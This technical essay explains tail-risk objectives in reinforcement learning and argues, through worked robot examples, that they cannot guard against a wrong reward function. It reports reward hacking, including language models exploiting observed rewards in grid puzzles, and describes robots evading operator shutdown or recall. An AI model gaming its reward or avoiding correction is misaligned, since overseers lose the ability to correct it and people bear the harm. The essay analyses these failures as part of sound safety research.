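# Why tail-risk objectives cannot protect against an agent being wrong about its goal

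## Two things an agent can be unsure of: what will happen, and what is wanted

Reinforcement learning builds software agents by trial and error. The agent acts, a formula scores the results, and training adjusts the agent to raise its scores. Most work in the field aims for a high average score, but an average can hide a rare disaster. Researchers with healthcare, finance, robotics or driving in mind have therefore developed tail-risk objectives, which rank ways of behaving by how bad their worst outcomes are. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) argues for these objectives on the grounds that an agent trained on the average alone stays exposed to rare, catastrophic events.

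Any tail-risk objective takes the scoring formula as given, but AI safety researchers have long worried that the formula may be wrong. It may leave out something people care about or reward something nobody wanted. A disaster that results from such an error can score well, and then it does not count among the worst outcomes. To judge whether caution about bad outcomes helps in such a case, we have to distinguish an agent's uncertainty about what will happen from its uncertainty about what its designers want.

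### Policy, reward and return

Take a robot vacuum cleaner. Its *policy* is the rule that settles what it does in every situation it may meet, such as turning left at a chair leg or going home when the battery runs low. A *reward function* attaches a number to each step, say one point for every gram of dust. The *return* is the sum of those numbers over one run, in this case an evening's cleaning:

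R = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H)

where s is the situation the robot is in, a is what it does there, and H is the number of steps. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, use this form; other papers let the run go on for ever and give later rewards less weight. Evenings differ, since somebody may move a chair or shut a door, so one policy can produce many different returns. A *risk-neutral* agent looks only at their mean.

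The owner wants a clean floor, an unbroken vase and some quiet after nine o'clock. A scoring that captured all of this would be the *true reward*. The robot instead receives a *proxy reward* of one point per gram of dust it collects, and it can score well on the proxy while doing badly on the true reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) repeats a textbook case in which the vacuum cleaner dumps the dust it has collected so that it can collect it again.

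Language models have the same problem in a less visible form. Their developers often train a second model on human ratings and use its scores as a proxy reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the true reward minus the proxy reward the "proxy gap". It counts a reward as misspecified whenever the proxy ranks options differently than the true reward does.

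### Four measures of risk

Suppose that the landing at the top of the stairs gathers a lot of dust, and that the designers have added a heavy penalty for falling down the stairs. A policy that includes the landing might have five possible outcomes:

| What happens that evening | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|
| The robot cleans everything | 50% | 100 |
| It misses a room | 30% | 80 |
| The battery runs low | 12% | 60 |
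| It gets stuck under the sofa | 5% | 20 |
| It falls down the stairs | 3% | −400 |

Cleaning the landing gives a mean return of 70.2, and avoiding it gives a return of 65 every evening. A risk-neutral robot therefore cleans the landing and falls about once a month.

The oldest remedy is a *variance penalty*, which subtracts some multiple of the variance from the mean. Variance measures how widely the returns spread around the mean. Here it is about 7,244, so with a multiple of 0.005 the landing policy's score drops to 34 and the robot stays away. But variance counts good surprises as well as bad ones. A policy that returned 65 on half of all evenings and 565 on the rest could never do worse than a steady 65, yet it would score only 2.5, so the penalty would favour the steady 65. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argues more generally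 that improving every outcome can make the penalised score worse. According to *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026), process engineers still like the measure because spread is what they want to control.

*Value at risk* at 5% is the lowest return x for which the chance of ending at x or below is at least 5%, so it does not depend on the upside. For the landing policy it is 20, because the fall alone has a probability of only 3%. Marthe and colleagues compare it to the harvest a farmer can count on with 90% confidence. But it does not measure how bad the returns below the cut-off are. If the fall lost the agent 4,000 points instead of 400, value at risk at 5% would still be 20.

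*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, repairs this by averaging over the whole tail. CVaR at 5% is the average return over the worst 5% of outcomes. In the example those consist of the fall, with its 3%, and another 2% taken from the evenings under the sofa:

(0.03 × (−400) + 0.02 × 20) / 0.05 = −232

With a fall that cost 4,000 the figure would be −2,392, so the severity of the disaster now matters. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, give the formula that covers every case, including lumpy distributions like this one:

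CVaR_α(R) = the maximum over b of { b − E[max(b − R, 0)] / α }

Here α is the size of the bad tail, E stands for the mean, and b is a trial threshold. For each b, the formula takes the average shortfall below b, divides it by α, and subtracts the result from b. CVaR is the largest value this gives, and the b that gives it is the value at risk. With b = 20, only the fall is below the threshold, by 420 points with a probability of 3%. The average shortfall is therefore 12.6, which becomes 252 when divided by 0.05, and 20 − 252 is −232 again. Setting α to 100% gives the plain mean, and shrinking it towards zero leaves only the worst outcome. Some papers state the level as 1 − α, so they write 0.95 for CVaR at 5%. CVaR can also be read as the mean return against an adversary who can change the probabilities within limits.

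*Entropic risk* takes the whole distribution and weights low returns exponentially:

(1/β) · ln E[exp(βR)], with β below zero for a risk-averse agent

For β close to zero, entropic risk is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so a small negative β acts much like a variance penalty. On the landing policy with β = −0.001, the exact formula gives 66.0 and the approximation gives 66.6, and the robot still prefers the landing to a sure 65. At β = −0.01, the approximation is far off, giving 34 where the exact formula gives −72. Jonnalagadda and colleagues criticize variance penalties for discarding this kind of information, since they keep only the distribution's mean and spread. Entropic risk is attractive mostly because it is easier to compute with. Marthe and colleagues point out that it is the only one of these measures that lets an agent plan backwards one step at a time, as it would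 for the mean, whereas the best policy for CVaR usually depends on how much reward the agent has already collected. The drawback of entropic risk is that few practitioners know how to choose β.

These measures all start from the same list of returns, and a single reward function produced every number on that list. If the designers had forgotten to penalise the fall, the last row of the table would show a modest positive number, and CVaR would not flag the fall as a risk.

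### Chance in outcomes, doubt about the goal

*Outcome risk* is chance in what happens when the policy runs. The literature calls it aleatoric risk, and the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls it internal uncertainty. It remains even when the agent knows everything about its situation except how chance events will turn out. *Reward uncertainty* is not knowing which reward function is the true one. It is a form of what Rigter and others call epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and which more data can reduce.

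But data reduce this uncertainty only if they bear on what the agent is unsure about. In most of this literature, the agent is unsure how its surroundings behave or what rewards it will receive, and experience settles both. A robot that receives a proxy reward can observe it for years and learn it exactly without learning what its owner wants. For that it needs other evidence, such as a correction, an answer to a question, or some understanding of how the designers came to write the proxy.

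Suppose the vacuum cleaner finds sheets of paper on the floor. It holds two *reward hypotheses*, which are candidates for the true reward, and assigns each a probability. Under the first, which it considers 90% likely, the paper is litter and removing a sheet earns 10 points. Under the second, which it considers 10% likely, the owner sorts papers on the floor and wants them left alone, so removing a sheet loses 60 points. The probabilities it assigns after taking its evidence into account form its *posterior*. A second robot knows what the owner wants but cannot tell litter from documents, and one in every ten sheets it finds is a document. Each robot expects to gain 3 points per sheet it removes. After a hundred sheets, the second robot will have about 300 points, because its gains and losses average out. The first will have either 1,000 points or minus 6,000, because a mistake about the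 goal repeats on every sheet. If a manufacturer has sold a million of these robots with the same posterior, the mistake also repeats in every house.

An agent's reward may be fixed or uncertain, and the agent may be neutral or averse to risk, which makes four combinations:

| | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward | Maximises the mean return under one reward function | Maximises CVaR, or another risk measure, of the return under one reward function |
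| Uncertain reward | Maximises the mean return, averaged over the reward hypotheses | Maximises the result under the worst hypothesis, or the average over the worst few |

Tail-risk objectives combine risk aversion with a fixed reward. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) shows that the same mathematics of caution can also apply when the reward is uncertain. It uses a curved utility function U, which weighs losses more heavily than gains, and a set of models i with probabilities pᵢ. An agent that maximises Σ pᵢ E[U(R) | i] is cautious about chance outcomes within each model. One that maximises Σ pᵢ U(E[R | i]) ignores chance within each model and is cautious about which model is true. The paper also defines a CVaR across models, which averages over those in which the policy does worst. Its models describe the environment, transitions and rewards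 together, but the formula also allows models that differ only in what people want.

That step is less common than one might expect. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, sorts agents in much the same way, by their attitude to risk and by whether they know their environment, but assumes throughout that the utility function is known. The goal can vary from one occasion to another, but the agent sees which goal applies before it acts.

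### When doubt about the reward changes nothing

It is tempting to think that an agent which is unsure of its goal will for that reason tread carefully. It need not. Let an agent hold hypotheses rᵢ with probabilities pᵢ, let it maximise its expected return, and suppose that it can learn nothing further about which hypothesis is true. Then, for any policy:

Σᵢ pᵢ · E[ Σₜ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = E[ Σₜ Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

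= E[ Σₜ m(sₜ, aₜ) ], where m(s, a) = Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ(s, a)

The first line only changes the order of the sums. This is valid because each run has the same probability under every hypothesis. What the owner wants does not affect how the world behaves, and it cannot affect how the agent behaves either, since the agent learns nothing. In the second line, m is the mean reward. The agent therefore ranks all policies exactly as it would if it were certain that m was the true reward.

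*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proved this for agents that infer a reward from an expert's behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) extended it to a robot that first watches a person and then works alone. In the paper's example, the person's relative preference for paperclips over staples is a number between 0 and 1, and the robot can infer from the person's behaviour only that the number is below one third. The robot then acts as though it were exactly one sixth. It can make 90 of either item or 50 of each, and it makes 90 staples because, on that assumption, they are worth 75 and the mixed batch is worth 50.

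The vacuum cleaner does worse under the same rule. Its mean reward for removing a sheet is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, so it removes the papers just as a robot with no doubts would. In an appendix to *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that planning on the expected reward would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve", so they use risk-averse planning instead.

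A posterior can still help a risk-neutral agent, because the mean reward may be a much better objective than the proxy. If the possible loss had been 100 points a sheet, the mean would have been −1 and the robot would have left the papers where they were. A severe enough harm can dominate the mean even at a low probability, but only if some hypothesis includes it.

Beyond this shift in the mean, reward uncertainty can change behaviour in only two ways. First, the agent can be cautious across its hypotheses about the reward. A robot that maximises CVaR at 10% over its hypotheses compares the loss of 60 with the zero it gets for doing nothing, and leaves the paper. Second, the agent may be able to learn about the reward, which the algebra assumes it cannot do. If the robot could ask its owner, and asking took one point off its reward, asking would be worth 8 points on average (0.9 × 10 − 1),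 even to a robot with no aversion to risk.

### Five kinds of failure

Catastrophes have different causes, and a method that prevents one kind may do nothing about another. Researchers can measure some of these differences in small test worlds. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted a 2017 set of grid puzzles into text and gave them to four language models. In some puzzles, the reward the agent observes measures what the designers want, while in others a separate score, hidden from the agent, measures it.

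The vacuum cleaner's fall down the stairs is an example of bad luck that the reward function penalises. The designers foresaw the fall, and the robot risked it. Plain mistakes also lower the score. In a puzzle with lava and a changing layout, where the observed and hidden rewards are the same, all four models scored below zero on average. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, misjudged whether it had lined up with the safe gap. The agent failed, but the reward function was sound, and anyone reading the scores would have seen that something was wrong.

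With *a harm that the reward leaves out*, the scores give no such sign. If the robot knocks over a vase on its way to the dust, its return is the same as if it had gone round the vase, because nobody thought of vases when specifying the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot to exempt his food and his family. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's puzzles, all the models took a shortcut through a hazardous area, whether or not a supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini earned 28.1 points of observed reward there and 13.4 of hidden reward.

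*Reward hacking* means earning a high proxy reward through behaviour that the true reward does not favour. It goes further than an omission, because the proxy rewards the bad behaviour itself. One example is the robot that empties its bag in order to refill it. Another is GPT-5-mini's result in a puzzle about watering tomatoes, where it earned 13.3 points of observed reward but only 3.4 of hidden reward. That gap is consistent with a model exploiting what it observes rather than doing the task. Çağatan and Zhao's most striking example, a boat that shuttles between two squares instead of completing laps, is weaker. The boat earned 9.4 points of observed reward, while a different model that sailed the course properly earned 24.1, so shuttling was a poor strategy even under the proxy.

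An agent may also learn a wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. If the vacuum cleaner is trained with a flawless reward in houses where dust always gathers along the walls, it may learn either to seek dust or to follow walls, and both would earn the same scores in training. In a house with dust in the middle of the room, a vacuum cleaner that had learned to follow walls would still navigate competently but miss that dust. Wang, Tian and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the terms closely related to reward hacking, but the two need very different remedies, because correcting the reward function fixes reward hacking but cannot fix a wrong goal learned from a reward that was already correct.

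The last kind is *resistance to correction*. Runs that end early collect less dust, so a robot that maximises dust has some reason to keep away from an owner about to switch it off. This is more serious than any single mishap, since an agent that evades correction also keeps whatever other faults it has. Tests for it are easy to misread. One of the grid puzzles includes a square, marked with the letter I, that may interrupt the agent. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 on the hidden measure of safe conduct, about as high as the puzzle allows. But its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an item to collect, walked into it, and concluded after the shutdown that it must have picked the item up. A model that understood the square might behave quite differently.

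## A courier robot: what a tail-risk objective can and cannot see

Researchers designed tail-risk objectives for one of these five failures, bad luck that the reward function penalises. It is easiest to work out how much they help with the other four by using an example small enough to compute by hand. The example below and its numbers are invented.

A courier robot carries one parcel across town each day by one of three routes. The bridge is the fastest. On 95% of days it earns the robot 10 points, and on the other 5% a gust blows the parcel into the river and the robot loses 50. The road is slow and sheltered, and earns 6 points every day. The third route is a shortcut through a chemical plant, which earns 6.5 points every day because it is slightly quicker than the road. These points are a proxy reward, which the designers based on speed and the condition of the parcel. They did not foresee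 that the robot's wheels would carry toxic residue from the plant to people's front doors. Under the true reward, each trip through the plant is worth −1,000. For the bridge and the road, the proxy and the true reward agree.

| Route | Proxy return | Proxy mean | Proxy CVaR at 5% | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 (95%) or −50 (5%) | 7 | −50 | 7 |
| Road | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Plant | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | −1,000 |

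The risk-neutral robot takes the bridge and loses about 18 parcels a year. The robot that maximises CVaR at 5% goes through the plant every day, and its logs show a steady 6.5 with no bad days.

Changing the tail size never makes the robot take the road, which a cautious person who knew about the residue would choose. For tails of 5% or more, the CVaR of the bridge is 10 − 3/α, where α is the size of the tail, and this exceeds 6.5 only when α is above about 86%. The robot goes over the bridge when the tail is larger than that and through the plant when it is smaller. The other risk measures don't lead it to the road either. Neither the plant nor the road has any spread, so a variance penalty, value at risk and entropic risk all rank the plant's sure 6.5 above the road's sure 6.

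The example favours the risk-neutral robot. If the plant earned more than 7 points, both robots would use it, and if it earned less than 6, neither would. If the forgotten harm were on the bridge instead, say because the bridge crossed a nature reserve, the risk-neutral robot would do the damage. So the example shows one way that aversion to tail risk can make harmful choices more likely, but not that it does so in general. A tail-averse robot gives up more average return to avoid a risk that the proxy penalises, so it will accept alternatives that a risk-neutral robot would reject, and the proxy does not distinguish the harmless ones from the harmful ones.

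A tail-risk objective doesn't prevent reward hacking either. Suppose the robot earns points by scanning parcels as delivered, and finds that it can scan them without leaving the depot, for a guaranteed 8 points a day. That beats all three routes on the mean and on CVaR at any tail size.

A tail-risk objective can even make the robot more resistant to correction. Suppose it has only two routes. On the road, an operator recalls it on 5% of days, and on those days it earns nothing. The back street avoids the operator and always earns 5. A risk-neutral robot takes the road, which averages 5.7. But the road's CVaR at 5% is 0, so a robot that maximizes CVaR takes the back street.

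### Same distribution, same score

None of this depends on the particular numbers. Write R_proxy(π) for the proxy return of a policy π and R_true(π) for its true return. A tail-risk objective J has the form

J(π) = ρ( distribution of R_proxy(π) )

where ρ is CVaR, value at risk, entropic risk, or anything else that one can compute from the distribution. If two policies have the same distribution of proxy return, they get the same J. R_true does not occur in the formula, so it cannot break the tie, however far apart the policies are on the true reward. Give the courier a cycle path that also earns 6.5 every day and harms nobody, and the robot has no reason to prefer it to the plant. Raise the damage at the plant from 1,000 to a million, and every score stays where it was. The plain mean is a function of the distribution too, so a risk-neutral agent has the same blind spot.

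Mathematicians call this property *law invariance*, "law" being another word for a probability distribution. *Monetary Measures of Risk* (Hamel, 2018) gives value at risk and CVaR as standard examples. It also presents a theorem by Kusuoka, later extended by others, about law-invariant measures that are convex (roughly, that never penalise diversification). Under some technical conditions, every such measure is a worst case over weighted averages of CVaRs at different tail sizes, with a penalty attached to each set of weights. Replacing CVaR with a more refined measure of this kind therefore changes how much tails of different sizes count. But the plant's CVaR is 6.5 and the road's is 6 at every tail size, so no choice of weights puts the road ahead.

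In finance, law invariance is mostly useful. *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures* (Shen, Van Oosten and Wang, 2024) explains that it makes risk measures usable in practice, because an analyst who has settled on a probability model needs only the distribution of gains and losses. The paper also explains that law invariance goes wrong when the model is unreliable. Before the 2008 crisis, questionable models of mortgage defaults understated the losses on mortgage-backed securities, so many firms held too little capital. The paper proposes weakening the requirement. An insurer with decades of data on property claims can trust the modelled distribution of those claims more than that of a stock with a short price history, even if the two distributions are the same. One of the paper's constructions takes the worst CVaR over a set of probability models that all agree about the property claims.

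With a measure like that, the courier's designers could distrust the gust statistics for a new bridge more than the travel times on an old road. It would not help with the plant, because in this framework the payoff of a position in each state of the world is fixed and only the probabilities of the states are in doubt.

The phrase "reward uncertainty" can mislead here because some authors use it for rewards that vary by chance. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) uses it for rewards that vary unpredictably, like the next change in a stock's price. The paper measures the gap between the reward an agent receives and the reward it expected when it acted. The robot gets exactly the reward it expects from the plant, so by that measure the plant carries no risk.

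### What the adversary may change

The dual form of CVaR makes its adversary precise and shows where the limitation comes from:

CVaR_α(R) = the minimum over ξ of E[ξ · R], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

The adversary chooses ξ, a multiplier for each outcome's probability, to make the average return as low as possible. No multiplier may exceed 1/α, and the new probabilities must add up to 1. For CVaR at 5%, the limit is 20, so on the bridge the adversary can raise the chance of a gust from 5% to 100%, which lowers the average return to −50. For CVaR at 10%, the limit is 10, so the chance of a gust rises only to 50% and the average return is −20.

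At the plant the adversary can do nothing, because the only outcome already has probability 1 and its multiplier must be 1. Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that the multipliers affect only events with a probability above zero, so an outcome to which the model gives zero probability stays at zero. The adversary can change only the probabilities of outcomes, so the value assigned to each outcome stays the same.

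Entropic risk has a similar dual form, which Hamel also gives. Its adversary can change the probabilities without a fixed limit, but incurs a penalty that grows as they move away from the original ones. This adversary also does not change the returns.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, gave this adversary a practical meaning. They proved that CVaR equals the average result under the worst errors, within a budget, in the agent's transition model, which holds the probabilities that each action leads to each next situation. At every step t of a run the adversary may multiply the transition probabilities by factors δₜ. The budget applies to the run as a whole:

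CVaR_α(R) = the minimum over δ₁, …, δ_T of the average return, where δ₁ · δ₂ · … · δ_T ≤ 1/α along every run

The proof starts from the fact that the probability of a run is the product of its transition probabilities. Multiplying those probabilities by the factors δ₁ to δ_T therefore multiplies the run's probability by the product of the factors. Limiting that product is the same as limiting ξ in the dual form. Chow and colleagues work with costs instead of returns, and the cost of each run stays the same throughout the derivation.

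Suppose the robot takes two parcels over the bridge on the same day, each with its own 5% risk. The adversary can make the first gust certain, but that uses up its whole budget, the factor of 20. The second crossing keeps its original odds and its average of 7, so the day's average is −50 + 7 = −43. Averaging the worst 5% of days gives the same figure. An adversary with a fresh factor of 20 at each crossing would make both gusts certain, for a total of −100. Chow and colleagues call that kind of objective "very conservative", since it lets the worst happen at every step.

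In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ni and Lai (2024) considered designers who already use CVaR but distrust their transition model. If the true probabilities may exceed the modelled ones by up to a factor K, the designers should use CVaR with a tail K times smaller. For example, if a courier uses CVaR at 10% and its designers think gusts could be twice as common as in their records, they should switch it to CVaR at 5%. Ni and Lai list errors in the reward or cost function among the problems of real applications, but their model treats the cost of each action as known and lets only the transitions vary. Some methods let the adversary shift the rewards a little, and these withstand small scoring errors, but the plant's score is wrong by 1,006.5 points.

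### Where the caution works

A tail-risk objective protects well against bad luck that the proxy penalises, and also against mistakes about how common that bad luck is. The risk-neutral courier's choice of the bridge depends heavily on the estimate that gusts come on 5% of days. If they come on 7%, the bridge averages 5.8 and the road is the better route. A designer who estimated the figure from a hundred days of weather records could easily be off by that much. In a town without a chemical plant, the robot on CVaR at 5% would take the road and be safe even if the estimate was wrong. If the estimate was right, it would lose an average of one point a day.

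Chow and colleagues measured the benefit in a simulation. A vehicle crosses a map of 64 by 53 squares with 80 obstacles. Each move adds a penalty of 1, hitting an obstacle adds 40 and ends the trip, and 5% of moves go in a random direction. They planned a risk-neutral policy to minimize the average total penalty and a second policy to minimize its CVaR at 11%. Then they altered the map, moving each obstacle to a neighbouring square with probability one half. In 400 runs on altered maps, the risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy failed 5 times. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's penalty was only about 4% higher.

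This result goes beyond the theorem, which covers only errors about where the vehicle will end up. In the simulation, each situation is a square on the map and the collision penalty belongs to the square, so moving an obstacle changes the penalties for two squares. The cautious policy still worked because a vehicle that keeps its distance from known obstacles in case it slips also keeps its distance from obstacles that are one square from their mapped positions.

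A tail-risk objective can help with a wrong reward when the true harm happens to coincide with a low proxy return. Suppose guards at the chemical plant catch the courier on one trip in twenty and confiscate the parcel, and it loses 50 points. The plant route's CVaR at 5% falls to −50, so the robot takes the road and no residue reaches people's doorsteps. But the robot is only avoiding the guards, so if it learns a way past them, those losses disappear from the tail and it goes back to the plant route.

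Later work found a fault in the algorithm that Chow and colleagues used to compute their policies, though not in the theorem. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample where the algorithm misses the best policy however finely it divides up the tail sizes. The algorithm's underlying equation holds for evaluating a fixed policy but can fail when the algorithm is also choosing the policy. Godbout and Durand showed that the algorithm's value for a policy is an upper bound on its CVaR, so the error makes policies look safer than they are. They recommend training a separate policy for each tail size that matters. The failure counts on the altered maps come from simulated runs, so they do not depend on the faulty equation.

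The same kind of caution can apply to a model that the agent has learned. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) trains agents on fixed sets of recorded experience, with no chance to try actions in the environment itself. Its method, 1R2R, fits an ensemble of models to the records, each of which predicts what will follow an action. During simulated training, it draws several next situations from the ensemble and makes the bad ones more likely, as the CVaR adversary would. In situations with few records, the models' predictions vary widely. Some of the draws are then bad, so the agent learns to avoid those situations.

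On a currency-trading task, adding risk aversion to the method raised the average score over the worst 10% of runs from 31.4 to 64.0 but lowered the overall average from 99.7 to 78.8. On a simulated HIV treatment task, it raised the worst-10% average from 41.2 to 53.9 and the overall average from 56.7 to 73.5, although the results without risk aversion varied widely between training runs.

Rigter and colleagues assume in their theory that the reward function is known. In practice, 1R2R also learns the rewards, but it learns them from the records, which for the courier would contain proxy rewards. If the records include many trips through the plant, each earning 6.5 points, the models' predictions agree and the robot treats the plant as safe. If they include no such trips, the predictions may well disagree, and the robot may stay away for reasons unrelated to residue.

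### Making the goal part of the state

A defender of tail-risk objectives can reasonably reply that the line between how likely an outcome is and what it is worth depends on how we describe the outcomes. If the state of the world includes a hidden variable that determines which reward function is the true one, then "the robot crosses the plant, and that is harmful" and "the robot crosses the plant, and that is harmless" are separate outcomes, each with its own probability. The adversary can raise the probability of the harmful one, so the same formula covers both luck and doubt about the goal.

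Researchers already set up problems this way. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an assistant that advises a decision-maker whose reward function depends on parameters the assistant cannot observe. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), a human and an agent both observe the state of the world, but only the human initially knows the true reward function, and the agent learns it later.

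The mathematics of CVaR over a hidden variable exists too. In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) gave an agent a prior over possible transition models and applied CVaR to its return, which varies with both chance and uncertainty about the model. They proved that the adversary then divides its budget between the two. Its multiplier for a model, times its multipliers for the transitions along a run, cannot exceed 1/α. The reward function is known in that paper, but the algebra would be the same if it were the hidden variable.

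So the objection is correct. What matters is what the probabilities range over, and in most work on tail risk they range over chance events and perhaps over models of the environment. Suppose the courier's designers add a hypothesis that the plant is worth −1,000 and give it a probability of 1%:

Mean of the plant = 0.99 × 6.5 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −3.565

CVaR at 5% of the plant = (0.01 × (−1,000) + 0.04 × 6.5) / 0.05 = −194.8

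Now neither robot goes near the plant. The risk-neutral one still takes the bridge, and the tail-averse one takes the road. With a probability as high as 1%, the hypothesis does the work by itself, since the mean has already turned negative. Aversion to risk makes a difference when the suspicion is much fainter. If the bridge is closed and the robot has to choose between the road and the plant, the choice depends on the probability of the harmful hypothesis as follows:

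| Probability that the plant is harmful | Mean of the plant | CVaR at 5% of the plant | Choice on the mean | Choice on CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.50 | 6.50 | Plant | Plant |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6.49 | 6.30 | Plant | Plant |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.40 | 4.49 | Plant | Road |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.49 | −13.63 | Road | Road |
| 1 in 100 | −3.57 | −194.80 | Road | Road |

The risk-neutral robot switches to the road when the probability passes about 1 in 2,000. The CVaR robot switches at about 1 in 40,000, because the adversary can multiply the probability by 20. That is a substantial gain for a designer who suspects a harm but cannot say how likely it is.

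The result also depends on whether the tail covers luck and hypotheses together, as it does here, or hypotheses alone. With the CVaR across models that Eriksson and Dimitrakakis define, the courier would ignore gusts and take the bridge. But a joint tail can miss a milder doubt about the goal when bad luck produces worse outcomes. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 4% chance that its crossings disturb nesting birds. If they do, a safe delivery over the bridge is worth −30 instead of 10, and a lost parcel is still worth −50. The bridge's CVaR at 5% is −50 with or without the birds, because gusts alone fill the tail. Researchers have also applied CVaR to reward hypotheses in experiments, where design choices such as what the tail covers affect the results.

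If the harmful hypothesis has a probability of zero, the objective gives no protection against it. Multiplying zero by 20 still gives zero, and a smaller tail only replaces the 20 with a larger number. More experience does not help either, because Bayes' rule also multiplies the existing probability, so a zero stays zero.

The robot can rule out a hypothesis that starts with a positive probability if it misreads its evidence. After a trip through the plant, the robot logs 6.5 points. If it treats this number as a reading of the proxy, the probability of the harmful hypothesis stays at 1%, because both hypotheses predict the same reading. If it treats the number as a sample of the true reward, it rules out the harmful hypothesis after one trip and uses the plant from then on.

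The assistant in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* instead learns about the goal from behaviour. It watches how the decision-maker responds to advice and calculates how likely that response would be under each possible reward function. The courier could learn in the same way from a complaint about its muddy wheels, but only if its designers had given it a hypothesis under which muddy wheels matter.

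## TrashBot: the same risk measure applied to outcomes and to goals

TrashBot is a simulated robot that picks up litter. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) trained it with six methods, none of which had access to the true reward. Two of the methods use CVaR. RAIL applies it to outcomes, under a single learned reward, and PG-BROIL applies it to reward hypotheses. The robot collected 1.1 pieces of trash per run with RAIL and 8.4 with PG-BROIL. Where each method applies CVaR may not explain the whole gap, because the two methods differ in other ways and PG-BROIL had some help that designers would not normally have.

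### CVaR over reward hypotheses

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed the objective behind PG-BROIL and named their method BROIL. It starts from a set of reward hypotheses rᵢ with probabilities pᵢ, which typically come from watching a person do the task. For each hypothesis, v(π, rᵢ) is the average return that policy π would earn if the hypothesis were true. The agent maximises

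λ · (mean of v(π, rᵢ) over the hypotheses) + (1 − λ) · (CVaR of v(π, rᵢ) over the hypotheses)

where the mixing weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the agent simply plans for the mean reward. At λ = 0 it considers only the hypotheses under which its policy does worst. Because v already averages over luck, the objective ignores chance events, like the CVaR across models that Eriksson and Dimitrakakis defined.

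One of the paper's examples is a factory whose machines age through four stages. Replacing parts is expensive, while doing nothing probably costs little but could cost a great deal, especially with old machines. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from these beliefs about costs and used CVaR at 1%. At λ = 1, the best policy never replaces anything. At λ = 0, it sometimes replaces parts in the second and third stages and always in the fourth. Policies with λ between 0 and 1 gave up a little average return for a large improvement in the tail.

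Caution across hypotheses doesn't always mean avoiding the unfamiliar, as another of their examples shows. An agent has to leave a grid of white and red cells after seeing one demonstration, which stayed on white. From one corner, the shortest way out crosses red. At λ = 0 the agent takes the shortcut. Two invented hypotheses show how this can happen:

| Route | White costs 1, red costs 10 | White costs 5, red costs 6 | Worst case |
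|---|---|---|---|
| Long way: six white cells | −6 | −30 | −30 |
| Shortcut: two white cells and one red | −12 | −16 | −16 |

The long way is bad if white cells also carry a large penalty, and the agent can't rule that out. Brown and colleagues also tried a version that subtracts the demonstrator's return under each hypothesis. If the demonstrator crossed six white cells, the long way scores 0 under both hypotheses, while the shortcut scores −6 under one and +14 under the other. The shortcut now has the lower worst-case score, so the agent goes the long way. In the paper's grid, this version avoided red completely at λ = 0. It is cautious partly because subtracting the demonstrator's return favors doing what the demonstrator did.

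BROIL's original algorithm is a linear programme, which needs a finite list of situations and known transition probabilities. Javed and colleagues replaced it with a policy gradient, a standard kind of training that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. The agent performs a batch of runs, and the algorithm scores every run under every hypothesis. It then finds the hypotheses in the worst tail and combines the verdicts on each action, giving hypothesis i the weight

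pᵢ · (λ + (1 − λ)/α) if it is in the tail, and pᵢ · λ if it is not

with α again the size of the tail. For TrashBot they used 20 equally likely hypotheses and CVaR at 5%, so the tail consists of a single hypothesis. With λ = 0.8, the worst hypothesis gets a weight of 0.05 × (0.8 + 0.2/0.05) = 0.24 and each of the others gets 0.04. The update therefore listens to all 20 but counts the worst one six times as heavily.

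At λ = 0, the worst hypothesis gets all the weight until the policy improves enough for a different one to become the worst. Javed and colleagues found that training could become unstable near λ = 0, and suspected that the abrupt cut-off between tail and non-tail was the cause. Entropic risk has no such cut-off, but it gave similar results.

### A bonus that is probably there

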